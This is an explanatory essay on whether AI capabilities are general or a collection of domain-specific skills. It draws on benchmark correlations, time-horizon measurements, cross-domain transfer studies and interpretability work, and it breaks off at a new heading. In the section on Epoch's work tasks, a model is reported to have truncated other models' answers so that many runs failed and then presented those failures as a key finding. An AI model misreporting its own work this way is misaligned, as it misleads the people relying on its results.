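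Very small gaps on Epoch's index mean little, because Epoch recalculates it as results come in. By late October 2026, Fable 5.1 was at 166, tied with Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The size of a point is also partly conventional. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

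Epoch found a second, much smaller component in its data, which was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. A colleague recognised this pattern as "Claude", and the top five models were all Claude models, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI. This matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents, so the component may reflect one company's priorities.

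### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve in which the odds of failure grow by a fixed factor, about 1.8 on average for its software tasks, whenever the task length doubles. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

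METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this measure to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's self-driving software. In science questions, maths contests and programming, horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Self-driving improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Progress did not clearly slow in any domain.

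So abilities improved together, but from very different levels. However, a gap of 40 to 100 times may overstate the difference in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of computer use, models with horizons of a few minutes were closer to the rest than the ratio suggests.

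The estimates for individual models are also imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

Models have since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of one of the tests METR used. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the main software tasks, the best models can now finish work that takes a person about a week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

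### Where the best models are still weak

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in maths and in reading and writing, seven points for reasoning about new problems, and none for storing long-term memories. Its network did not change as people used it, so it could remember something later only if the surrounding software saved it.

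The gap in reasoning has probably narrowed a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level maths.

Current models are weakest where success is hard to define. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

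Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and they also fell short of the standard for an employee.

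Models are still better at some subjects than others. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 domains, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it is close to expert level at most intellectual work on a computer but still falls well behind people at parts of many tasks.

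The gap between tidy and messy work may be larger than the gaps between subjects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares ECI-based estimates of METR horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The two sets of figures come from different methods, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But METR also found in its original research that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

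This pattern doesn't fit either side of the argument well. If shortcuts were scattered at random among subjects, weaknesses should be scattered too, yet many of them seem to have a common cause. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and judgment is much harder to train this way. But if all these abilities depended on a single underlying ability, so much training on maths and code should have improved judgment more than it apparently has.

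### Even performance as tasks get harder

Correlations describe a group of models, but a single system can also be more or less general. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) defines a general agent as one with similar success across a wide range of tasks. Generality is therefore separate from ability, since a system that fails at everything is as general by this definition as one that succeeds at everything.

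In later work, he and his colleagues took the difficulty of tasks into account. Given 100 tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty, one agent might solve every task up to level five and none above it, while another solves five tasks at every level. Both solve 50, but the first agent is more general because its failures are all due to difficulty. The second solves some tasks and fails others of the same difficulty, as we would expect if the localisation claim were true.

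GPT-5's results partly resemble the second agent's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of these tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the time a task takes people fully measured its difficulty, and GPT-5 were perfectly general, it should have succeeded about half the time on nearly every task. Some tasks must have suited it much better than others, even though most were in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

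Spearman noticed that abilities were less closely related among more able people. In one comparison, the average correlation between tests was 0.78 for a group of low ability and 0.47 for a group of normal ability. If the same were true of AI, stronger systems would be more specialised. Hernández-Orallo looked for this effect in programs from a 2015 video-game competition and in simple programs acting in worlds built from elementary cellular automata, and found it in neither. These agents were very different from language models, but the results give no reason to expect that generality must decline as ability grows.

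### Could investment alone explain the correlations?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

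The example with three tests shows how hard it is to tell these worlds apart. Suppose maths, coding and law have nothing in common, and a model's score in each depends only on the data and computing power its developer devotes to that subject. Developers with more money spend more on all three. If total budgets account for 70% of the variance in each score and unrelated differences for the other 30%, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.7. The first component again accounts for 80% of the variance, even though the localisation claim is entirely true.

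Including old, weak models makes the correlation higher. Suppose we keep only recent models, whose budgets differ half as much. The variance due to budgets falls to a quarter, from 0.7 to 0.175, while the unrelated part stays at 0.3. The correlation is now

0.175 / (0.175 + 0.3) ≈ 0.37,

and the first component carries 58%. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. However, the correlation would also fall in a deep world if researchers looked only at similar models. A decline like the one Krakauer reports would therefore not show which world we live in, even with a larger sample.

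The correlations also depend on the choice of tests. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are economically valuable and widely used, and developers have good reason to work on those skills. METR adds that people may create benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. Nobody tests whether models can predict distant cells of Rule 30 without running it, and if every model failed, their identical scores would not affect the correlations.

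The choice of systems also raises the correlations. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score, which leaves out specialists like AlphaFold and Stockfish. If researchers included them and gave them zero for every test they can't take, the correlations would fall. Scores in unrelated domains rise together partly because the systems being compared are products that companies designed to be general.

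Even so, the correlations are good evidence that one system can be competent in many domains. If abilities interfered with each other as badly as in Armstrong's imagined world, developers would have had trouble raising scores in maths, science and coding in the same model. In a contingent world, developers could still raise all these scores, but they would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. Epoch doubts that there is any limit in principle to how much developers can include in training.

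### What would separate the explanations

Researchers could compare models trained with the same amount of computing power. In a contingent world, using more of it on one subject would leave less for the others. If developers divided it among three unrelated subjects in different ways, the average correlation between the subjects' shares would be −0.5, and scores should tend to show the same trade-off. With ten subjects, the average would be only about −0.1. In a deep world, scores would stay positively correlated as long as some developers used their computing power better than others.

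Ruan and colleagues' study comes closest to this comparison. Within a family of models, general capability rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, but some families gained more capability than others from the same amount. A difference in efficiency that holds across subjects is easier to explain if a general ability exists. But a family would also look more efficient if its developer had better data in every subject.

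The differences between Claude and OpenAI's models point slightly the other way. The two companies' budgets are probably similar enough for trade-offs to be visible, and their models do have different strengths. Epoch counts this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Claude's skill as a coding agent did not make it exceptional at advanced maths. Developers also spend heavily on industry-specific training data, which they would have less reason to do if general training improved everything, though they might do so even if the data also helped in other domains.

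Another approach is to use tests that nobody has trained for. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on. Epoch's work tasks are a reasonable candidate, and the two models that did best on them, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were also at or near the top of the ECI. That favours a general factor, but only six models were tested, and the tasks included coding and data analysis.

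Progress may also have spread to games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. If no developer trained for the game, this is a clear case of progress spreading to a new domain, but developers seldom disclose enough to confirm it. Researchers can settle such questions only by controlling the training themselves, for example by training the same network with and without one domain.

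## Whether training in one domain improves another

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training one copy of a network on maths alone and another on maths and law, then testing both on maths. Transfer is positive if the copy also trained on law does better, and the two domains interfere if it does worse.

Whether training in one domain appears to improve another depends on what the researchers hold fixed. Adding law texts to a fixed set of maths problems might slightly improve a network's maths, but using the same computing power to train on more maths problems might improve it more.

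The effect of training in one domain on another also depends on the network's size. Both domains change the same weights, so a small network may improve at one only by getting worse at the other, while a larger network can learn both. If the localisation claim is true, training a big enough network on both should cause no interference but also bring no benefit. Interference that shrinks with size is therefore consistent with both sides of the argument, and only a benefit counts as evidence of shared structure.

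### Text, speech and images in one network

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, carried out more than 250 training runs with seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and molecules written as strings of symbols. The networks had between 8 million and 30 billion parameters. For seven pairs of data types, the researchers trained networks on equal amounts of each and measured the loss, a number that is lower when a network predicts its data better. They fitted this formula:

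loss on the mixture = (loss of a network trained only on type 1 + loss of a network trained only on type 2) / 2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the total amount of data. The constants differ for each pair of data types. C is the most that the two types can help each other. The last two terms measure competition, and they shrink as the network and the data grow. If C is larger than the sum of those two terms, the mixed network beats the average of two separate networks of the same size.

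Whether mixing helps can depend on the network's size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is 0.10, α is 0.3, and the competition term A/N^α is 0.25 for a network with 1 billion parameters, with enough data to make the last term negligible. Mixing then raises the loss by 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. With 30 billion parameters, the competition term falls to 0.25 / 30^0.3, or about 0.09, so mixing lowers the loss by about 0.01.

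For speech and text, the formula predicted that training on both would begin to help rather than hurt performance at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a network with 30 billion parameters on slightly more than 45 billion tokens, and training on both did help. Speech and text were a favourable pair because recorded speech contains the same words and grammar as text. The researchers did not test the other six pairs at that size.

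A newer study, *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It trained 268 networks with up to 8.3 billion parameters on text, images and audio, and found that text and images interfered with each other. In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. Images harmed audio even more than text, while audio had no clear effect on either.

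The data types also competed for the network's capacity. When text made up a tenth of the training data, the network performed on text as if it had only 66% of its parameters. At the same share, the figure was 47% for images and 19% for audio.

The harm shrinks as networks grow, but this study can't show whether it would turn into a benefit, because a harmful combination stays harmful at every size in the fitted formula, which has no constant like C. The transfer estimates are also imprecise, since the formula fits the average run just as well without them. The overall figure for images combines two opposite effects. Training on text made networks better at predicting captions from images but worse at generating images from captions. Some help with captions is unsurprising, since predicting them is partly a language task.

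Mixing two kinds of data doesn't by itself teach a network how they are related. In one experiment in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026), a network was given a picture of one digit and a recording of another, and had to give the last digit of their sum. Neither input alone helps predict the answer. Adding unpaired pictures or recordings never improved the network's answers. Only paired examples did, and it needed at least about 2,900 of them before it improved at all. When it was trained on all the paired examples first and the unpaired ones afterwards, it learned the task and then forgot it. A generalist system may similarly need examples that combine two fields, not just many examples from each.

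### Adding more languages

Researchers can compare many more domains by treating each language as one. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (*ATLAS*, 2025) carried out 774 training runs with data from more than 400 languages, and estimated how much training on each of 38 languages helps or harms performance in each of the others.

The researchers first recorded the loss a network reached after training on 42 billion tokens of one language, such as Swahili. They then trained a second network on equal parts Swahili and French until it reached the same loss on Swahili. If French made no difference, the second network would need 84 billion tokens in total, and the score would be 0. If it needed only 63 billion, the score would be +0.5, and if it needed 105 billion, the score would be −0.5.

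In these 2-billion-parameter networks, the average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't, so most pairs interfered. Clear exceptions included Spanish with Portuguese and Swedish with Norwegian. English was one of the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. Help often went only one way, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost uncorrelated with how much it was helped in return.

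Results for large numbers of languages look better. Longpre and colleagues fitted the loss for each language as

L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is now the amount of data per language. L is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The exponent 0.11 is positive because each added language takes up some capacity. The exponent −0.04 is negative because each language needs slightly less data of its own when there are others to learn from.

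A network needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much data in total to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them. That is 32% less data per language. If the languages had nothing in common, the network should need about four times as many parameters and as much data per language as before, so these results are strong evidence of shared structure. But people use all languages to describe the same world, and it would be rash to expect chess and proteins to have as much in common.

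### From maths to other subjects

Many recent experiments take a language model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further in one domain. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate solutions from another source.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, in both ways on the same maths problems. A larger model wrote the solutions used in the supervised training. These are some of the scores, in per cent.

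| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

In one study, reinforcement learning on maths raised scores on all 12 tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them on seven, including one maths test. The domains were the same in both cases, so the training method can affect whether training in one domain helps or harms performance in another.

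Some of the gains look too large to be new skills learned from maths. A model that goes from 11% to over 65% on a planning test after training only on maths could probably already do much of the planning, but had not been working through the problems or presenting its answers properly.

Whether training in one domain improves another also depends on the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same maths problems to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B by reinforcement learning. On many tasks outside maths, one model got better and the other got worse.

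Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared the strategies Qwen used before and after training, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the attempts after training used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 earlier attempts at that question, though the original model might have used it in a larger sample. They conclude that reinforcement learning can produce such changes just by altering how often a model uses strategies it already has. The model then gets better in another domain if that domain needs a strategy that maths training rewards, and worse if it needs one that the model now rarely tries.

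Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also found evidence that the benefit of training in another domain depends on what a model has already learned. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains, then tested them on all six. Maths, coding and science improved after training in other domains. Logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting what a program does without running it improved little unless the model trained on them directly. Results were similar at both sizes. The researchers suggest that the models' original training included much more maths, code and science. If so, training in another domain mostly brought out existing knowledge, and the models had little of it in the less familiar domains.

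A model trained on all six domains together did about as well as each specialist, and sometimes better. This is good evidence against the kind of severe interference Armstrong imagined, but it doesn't show that training on the domains together needs less data, because the mixed model trained on 18,000 problems and each specialist on only 3,000.

Other experiments did find interference. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on four domains together did worse than separately trained models in maths, chat and following instructions, and by a smaller margin in coding. This model was smaller than the ones Cheng, Hao and colleagues used, but the domains and training also differed, so size may not explain the different result. In *Gym-V* (2026), which tests models on visual tasks, training on a broad range of problems tended to transfer to others, while narrow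 training could do harm. For example, a model that practised crossing a frozen lake without falling in got worse at the number puzzle *2048*. The researchers traced the worst cases to a default strategy the model had learned, which worked in one domain but was wrong in the other.

Studies disagree even about how well training in maths transfers to other domains. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), maths was the only one of four domains in which training improved performance in all the others. In *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), maths was among the least transferable domains. Both results could be right if transfer depends on the starting model and the choice of tests.

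It is also unclear how much of the transfer depends on the subject of the training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts improves maths and coding almost as much as training on maths does. Chat prompts contain little algebra, so the models must mostly have become better at using what they already knew. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model. After the model was trained on 1,700 coding tasks, its scores on six other benchmarks rose by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. The researchers think it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of the domains. The largest gain was on a test with only 20 tasks, where the model solved one before the training and five after it.

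Habits such as checking one's work and persisting until a task is done are useful in almost every domain, so they are a form of shared structure. But they are not shortcuts in the sense of the original argument, because a model that checks its work carefully still needs a method for predicting the shape of a protein.

### Narrow mechanisms inside the networks

Looking inside a network can show whether two abilities use the same parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models do simple sums. They found many neurons that each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and made certain answers more likely, rather than a general procedure like the one children learn at school. For 47 + 35, one rule might favour answers between 80 and 90, and another answers that end in 2. Neither rule gives the answer alone, but together they point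 to 82. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". Even an ability as narrow as addition can therefore consist of many smaller ones.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues had already proposed a similar picture of everything a network learns. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, and that a network learns the most often used pieces first. Suppose the kth most often used piece is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). Once a network has learned the first n pieces, the frequencies of the rest add up to a total roughly proportional to n^−α. With α = 0.3, learning ten times as many pieces halves the remaining error.

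The average error would then fall smoothly as networks grow, even if the network learned each piece suddenly and the pieces had nothing in common. So smooth scaling laws are not evidence of one general ability that steadily improves. They are not evidence against shared structure either, because a single piece may be useful in many domains. Michaud and colleagues found signs that a small language model had learned one such piece, continuing a numbered sequence, which could help with a recipe, a contract or a program.

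### Mechanisms that serve many purposes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out its last digit. The second part included what was effectively an entry in an addition table, active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same entry was also active when the model worked out the year in which a volume of a scientific journal appeared, which shows that a mechanism with a very narrow job can be useful in many subjects.

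The same researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the network's activity was the same in all three languages, including parts that represented smallness and the idea of an opposite. Other parts were specific to each language. The proportion of features shared across languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, which fits the finding that larger networks handle many languages better. These methods reveal only part of what a network does, and the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

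Training in one domain can also help another in some parts of a network while interfering with it in others. Two domains help each other when their training examples push the network's weights in the same direction, and interfere when they push in opposite directions. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that the pushes from maths problems and from general questions looked almost unrelated across the whole network, but consistently agreed or consistently conflicted within particular parts. Two domains can therefore share mechanisms and still show no overall transfer, because interference elsewhere in the network cancels out the benefit.

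A generalist can thus be an ensemble internally, as DragonGod's essay suggested, and still be a single system. Whether the localisation claim is true of it depends on how many domains each part serves. The evidence so far shows many small parts, some of which serve several domains, but nobody has fully counted them in a large model.

### What "experts" in a network do

Many current models use a design called mixture of experts, a name that suggests a collection of specialists. In the networks that Khandelwal and colleagues trained, each layer had 16 optional experts, which are small networks, and one more expert that processed every token. A component called a router chose two of the optional experts for each token.

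The networks used these experts in almost the same proportions for text as for images. On a scale from 0 (identical use) to 1 (completely separate), the difference was at most 0.026 at every network size, and about 0.003 in the largest networks. The French company Mistral also found no obvious division by topic among the experts in its model Mixtral. One reason may be that developers usually train the router to use all the experts about equally.

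A mixture-of-experts model can hold many more parameters than it uses for any one token, so knowledge of proteins takes up storage but adds little to the computing needed to answer a question about law. This design does not prove that the model is a set of subject specialists. If text and images use the same experts, that does not prove they share mechanisms either, because they could depend on different neurons within each expert.

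### Are human experts any different?

In *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), the philosopher Daniel Kilov argues that people are also collections of narrow abilities. Kilov is responding to a paper in which David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell describe intelligence as doing "more with less", by applying a few deep ideas to many problems. Human experts, Kilov says, mostly do more with more.

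He cites research finding that radiologists are no better than other people at spotting the hidden character in *Where's Waldo?* pictures, and that neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart conditions. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of that advantage disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones.

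People often fail to use an idea from one field in another, even when they have just learned it. In a 1980 study, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only three of 15 participants found this solution without a hint. In other versions, where the researchers said the story might help, 76% to 100% found at least part of it. Most participants who got no hint knew the idea but didn't recognise that it applied.

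Kilov concludes that an AI made of millions of separate specialist modules, an "archipelago of experts", should count as general intelligence because human intelligence is much the same.

His evidence is mostly about performance at the top of a field, where small details decide the result, and is less relevant to ordinary competence. A neurologist may be poor at cardiology by a cardiologist's standards and still much better at it than someone with no medical training. People also have only one lifetime to practise, so few become experts in more than one or two fields, whereas a network can train on the writings of every profession.

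Even if expertise is as narrow as Kilov claims, that doesn't rule out one system having many kinds of it. The same person can be a surgeon, drive a car and speak three languages. Kilov's archipelago would be a single competent system whose skills share nothing, which the earlier arithmetic on parameters showed to be possible.

### The cost of one generalist and many specialists

If a collection of unconnected abilities is enough, developers could also build a separate model for each one. The forum essay *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* asks whether anything of value would be lost if a set of narrow models had all the abilities people want from a general one. The essay identifies as an assumption the common answer that one general model is cheaper because it learns shared material only once. General models are very expensive to train and run, interference may waste some of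 the effort, and the evidence so far may favour specialists.

If the formula from the language experiments by Longpre and colleagues holds from one language to 100, a single network for 100 languages needs roughly three times as many parameters as a network for one language, and roughly 87 times as much computing power to train.

| | 100 separate networks | One network for 100 languages |
|---|---|---|
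| Parameters to store | 100 | about 3 |
| Training data | 100 | about 28 |
| Computing power for training | 100 | about 87 |
| Computing power per token in use | 1 | about 3 |

All figures are multiples of what one single-language network needs. The generalist saves a lot of storage and data but only 13% of the training computation, and it takes more computation to run, though a mixture of experts could reduce this. By the earlier arithmetic, storage this small would mean that about 98% of what each language requires is common to all of them. For domains with less in common, the generalist would save less, and the small saving in training could easily become a loss.

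Needing less data may matter most, because many languages have little written text. It also matters in other domains where examples come from slow or costly experiments.

Developers can combine general and specialised training. Longpre and colleagues compared 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on one language with multilingual models that were then specialised in that language. The models that began as multilingual were better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A general model is therefore a good starting point for a specialist unless there is a great deal of data. The comparison excludes the cost of training the general model, which developers pay once and can spread over many specialists.

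Developers can also merge the weights of several specialist models into one network. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) finds that specialists trained by reinforcement learning conflict less when merged than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Similarly, in the study by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning damaged other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did.

The training needed for a task that nobody planned for is harder to estimate. The forum essay compares a system with 1,000 separate abilities and one with only 100 that extend to slightly unfamiliar problems. It suggests that the second is more valuable only if it can keep using each new ability to reach the next. The reinforcement learning experiments give mixed evidence about this. Practising maths made models better at coding, but practice in other domains did little to improve their performance on logic puzzles,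 so a developer who wanted that ability would have had to train for it separately.

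## Why general-purpose learning works, and what that shows about the world

Similar neural networks, trained in similar ways, now write text, recognise pictures, transcribe speech, predict protein structures and forecast the weather. In each case, the training procedure measures the error in the network's predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no procedure beats guessing on average over all possible problems. The domains where this one works must therefore have something in common that most possible problems lack. The computer scientist Cristopher Moore thinks language models work so well because the real world is full of patterns and hierarchies (Machine Learning Street Talk, *The Day AI Solves My Puzzles Is The Day I Worry*, 2025).

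"The same kind of network" is a loose description, because the designers built some knowledge of each domain into the network. AlphaFold compares positions in a protein three at a time, and GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, passes information between points on a mesh that covers the globe. We can be sure only that the domains share whatever makes layered networks and gradual adjustment work.

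### Simple laws of physics

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, ask how networks with only a few million weights can recognise cats well. A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms. An arbitrary rule for recognising cats would need a separate probability for each form, far more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. For n inputs with v possible values each, the number of weights a network needs grows roughly as v × n instead of v^n.

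They answer that the data come from physical processes, whose laws are unusually simple in three ways. The laws are low-order, meaning their formulas rarely multiply more than four quantities together. They are local, so things directly affect only what is next to them, and symmetric, so the same laws hold at every place and time.

Lin and colleagues give the example of a microphone that records air pressure at n moments. A formula for how likely each recording is could involve any combination of the measurements, so it could need infinitely many adjustable numbers. If the logarithm of the probability contains no products of more than two measurements, it needs

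(n + 1)(n + 2) / 2

numbers, or 501,501 for a thousand measurements. If only neighbouring moments interact, a few thousand are enough. If the formula is also the same at every moment, it needs only three: one for each measurement, one for its square and one for its product with the next measurement.

Physical processes also tend to produce data in stages, and a network with many layers can work backwards through those stages one at a time. For example, about ten numbers describe the early universe as a whole. They determine how matter clumped together, which determined the pattern of the microwave radiation that still reaches Earth. Our galaxy and the telescope then add noise. For the Planck satellite, these stages turned about ten numbers into about a trillion. Using more layers can also reduce the number of neurons needed. Multiplying 20 quantities together takes more than a million neurons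 in a single hidden layer, but only about 80 in a deep network that multiplies two at a time.

Lin and colleagues accept that data can become very complicated if some variables are missing. They also show that a small enough network exists, but not how training finds it. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that the latter is the more interesting question.

The argument has a more serious limit, because Rule 30 meets all three conditions. Its formula multiplies at most two cells together, involves only neighbours and is the same everywhere. Simple laws make it easy to learn what happens next, but they don't guarantee a shortcut for predicting what happens much later.

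### Functions built from small pieces

Tomaso Poggio, who studies learning in brains and machines at MIT, has an explanation that doesn't depend on physics. A function is compositionally sparse if it is a combination of smaller functions that each have only a few inputs, and the number of pieces grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. *Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), a review by Poggio and colleagues, discusses functions arranged as a binary tree. With eight inputs, such a function looks like this:

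f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇( h₅( h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₆( h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈) ) ).

Suppose every input and every intermediate result has ten possible values. A table of f has 10^8, or 100 million, entries, while tables of the seven small functions have 700 entries in total. A deep network can take advantage of this by representing the small functions in successive layers.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, proves that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, meaning that it can be built from small functions that each take only a few inputs. The proof turns a program that calculates the function into a circuit of logic gates, which are the small functions.

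The theorem is too general to explain why learning succeeds. Running Rule 30 for a million steps also computes a compositionally sparse function, and so does a good cipher, but nobody knows how to learn either from examples. For Rule 30, the small functions are the individual cell updates, so listing them saves no work.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) objects that some physical problems aren't compositionally sparse. Its example is the path of a mass attracted by many others, which doesn't depend on just a few small functions. But a computer can approximate the path by adding up the attractions pair by pair over many short time steps. This calculation is made up of a great many small functions, which the definition of compositional sparsity allows.

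### A bias towards simple outputs

In 2018, Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis described a bias that appears in many processes that turn inputs into outputs. If someone picks an input at random, the probability of getting a particular output x is at most

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b),

where K(x) is an estimate of the output's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants for the process. If a is 1 and b is 0, an output with a complexity of 10 bits can have a probability of up to about one in a thousand, and one with 30 bits at most about one in a billion. Since this is only an upper limit, some simple outputs may be rare too.

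RNA molecules, for example, are sequences of chemical letters that fold into shapes, and a random sequence is much more likely to fold into a given simple shape than a given complicated one. A simple shape usually depends on only some of the letters, so many sequences produce it. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), this bias toward simple outputs requires a process that is simple to describe and has many more inputs than outputs. The bound also works well for systems of differential equations and for a model of financial trading.

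*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies the same reasoning to neural networks. The input is now the network's weights, and the output is the function the network computes. Random weights should therefore produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, which fits the bias that Goldblum and colleagues found in untrained networks.

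The bound could therefore explain why real data and neural networks are both biased towards simplicity. The explanation is incomplete, because the bound assumes random inputs, and neither trained weights nor evolved RNA sequences are picked at random.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

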